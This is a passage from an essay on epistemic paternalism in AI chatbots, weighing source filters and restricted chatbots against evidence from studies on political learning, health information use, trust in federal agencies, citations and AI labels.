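A filtered training corpus affects people whom the developer never consults and who can't lift the restriction. Removing repetitive pages doesn't meaningfully interfere with anyone's inquiry. Tilde's filter on Russian text comes much closer to interference, because it was meant to protect people from propaganda and probably deleted honest writing too. To justify the filter, Tilde would have to show that a narrower one couldn't have achieved the same purpose. Disclosing the filter helps other developers, who can add a search tool to fill the gap, but does little for a user who can't tell which answers it has changed.

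A restriction the user can switch off isn't paternalistic if the user turned it on. If the operator turned it on, how much it interferes depends on how easy the switch is to find. Such a default is defensible for drug doses or voting procedures. Parents might reasonably lock the switch on a young child's account. Bullock calls interference with people who can't make decisions about their own inquiry "soft" paternalism, and most people accept it in schools.

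Chatbots also make it unusually easy to consult users. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines a library visitor who wants to read about the Vietnam War. A well-read stranger hides the least reliable book. This may be a favour, but people's interests change as they read, and by asking, the stranger might have learned that the book was a good introduction to a side topic the reader cared about. A chatbot can ask in one sentence whether the user wants only official sources, or offer the doubtful source with a warning. An operator whose chatbot could do this has little excuse for deciding on the user's behalf.

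### Do users need protecting?

A paternalist has to show that people would do worse without the interference. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most relevant evidence. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users had used one to look into politics or current affairs before the vote, a group the researchers estimated at up to 13% of eligible voters.

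In the main experiment, 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an internet search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

Research with chatbots or search made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, widening the gap between the two by 0.26 units in the researchers' statistical model. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02 units, and chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. In separate tests with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to flatter the user's existing views or to argue for one side made no detectable difference to what people learned.

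The researchers conclude that chatbots and search were equally effective, but their figures don't quite establish this. They decided in advance that a difference smaller than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. To show that the two methods are equivalent, the whole plausible range for the difference should fall within those limits, but it ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The true difference could be as much as half the benefit of doing the research at all, in favour of the chatbot, or about a third of it in favour of search.

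Even so, the study weakens the case for protecting people from general chatbots on familiar political topics, because participants were better informed on average after using them. It doesn't show that a restricted chatbot would have done worse, since the researchers didn't test one. Some participants may also have been misled despite the average improvement, and the study didn't cover planted stories on obscure subjects, where the case for protection is strongest.

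Health is a harder case, partly because some people have few alternatives to AI. In 2026 polling by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 32% of adults said they had used AI for health information in the past year. One in five of those users gave trouble getting or affording care as a reason. Without a chatbot's answer, they may get no advice at all, so a refusal could harm them more than it would harm someone with a doctor. They may also be less likely to have a doctor who would correct a wrong answer.

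Among people who had used AI for physical health information, 69% trusted it at least a fair amount to be reliable, and 31% did not. About eight in ten non-users distrusted it. These figures measure what people say about AI in general, not whether they can recognise a particular wrong answer. Still, they give no reason to think that the public accepts whatever a chatbot tells it.

### Would users accept the protection?

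Restricting a chatbot to an authority's sources won't persuade people who distrust that authority. In January 2026, shortly after the US government changed its childhood vaccine schedule, KFF polled people about their confidence in federal health agencies.

| Confident that the agencies… | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Ensure vaccines are safe and effective | 46% |
| Make recommendations on the childhood schedule | 44% |
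| Base decisions on science | 38% |
| Act independently | 34% |

Distrust crossed party lines. Only 51% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 40% of Republicans had at least some confidence in the agencies on the childhood schedule. By early March, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had said they would not fully follow the new schedule. A chatbot limited to federal sources would therefore rely on agencies that most adults, and many state governments, don't fully trust on this subject.

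People also distinguish between an agency's staff and its leaders. KFF cites a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 67% of Americans were confident that career scientists at the federal health agencies give trustworthy information, while 43% said the same of the agencies' leaders. Curators can account for this difference if they approve particular studies or reviews, but not if they simply approve the CDC's web address.

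How much people trust an authority or an answer doesn't show whether it is right. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans AI answers to questions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and vaccines. Adding references made people trust the answers more, and the increase was about the same when the references were invalid or made up. The increase was larger among people with less education.

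Citations to respected bodies may make an AI system's answer more convincing whether or not those bodies support it. This is a problem for the idea that users can rely on a curated list because someone competent has approved its sources. The people most affected may be those least able to check the citations, who are the people restriction is supposed to protect.

Labels may not protect them either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as the work of an AI or of a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels.

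Those labels identified the author, not the limits of the sources, so a notice that a chatbot reads only government websites might have a different effect. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same answer, telling only some of them about the restriction, and recording who looks elsewhere. If hardly anyone does, disclosure would still let people choose, but it would do little to correct their beliefs.

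Users shouldn't have to do all the checking themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that evaluating complex AI reasoning can overburden people, and calls for research on interfaces that let users see the evidence behind a claim when they want to. For a restricted chatbot, such an interface could show which sources the list excludes as well as those the answer cites.

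Operators may have a commercial reason not to build a chatbot that tells users when sources are missing. When Li and Aral highlighted parts of an answer to show how confident the AI was, people trusted the answer less, even where the highlighting indicated high confidence. If a note about missing sources has the same effect, a chatbot that includes one could lose users to a chatbot that doesn't.
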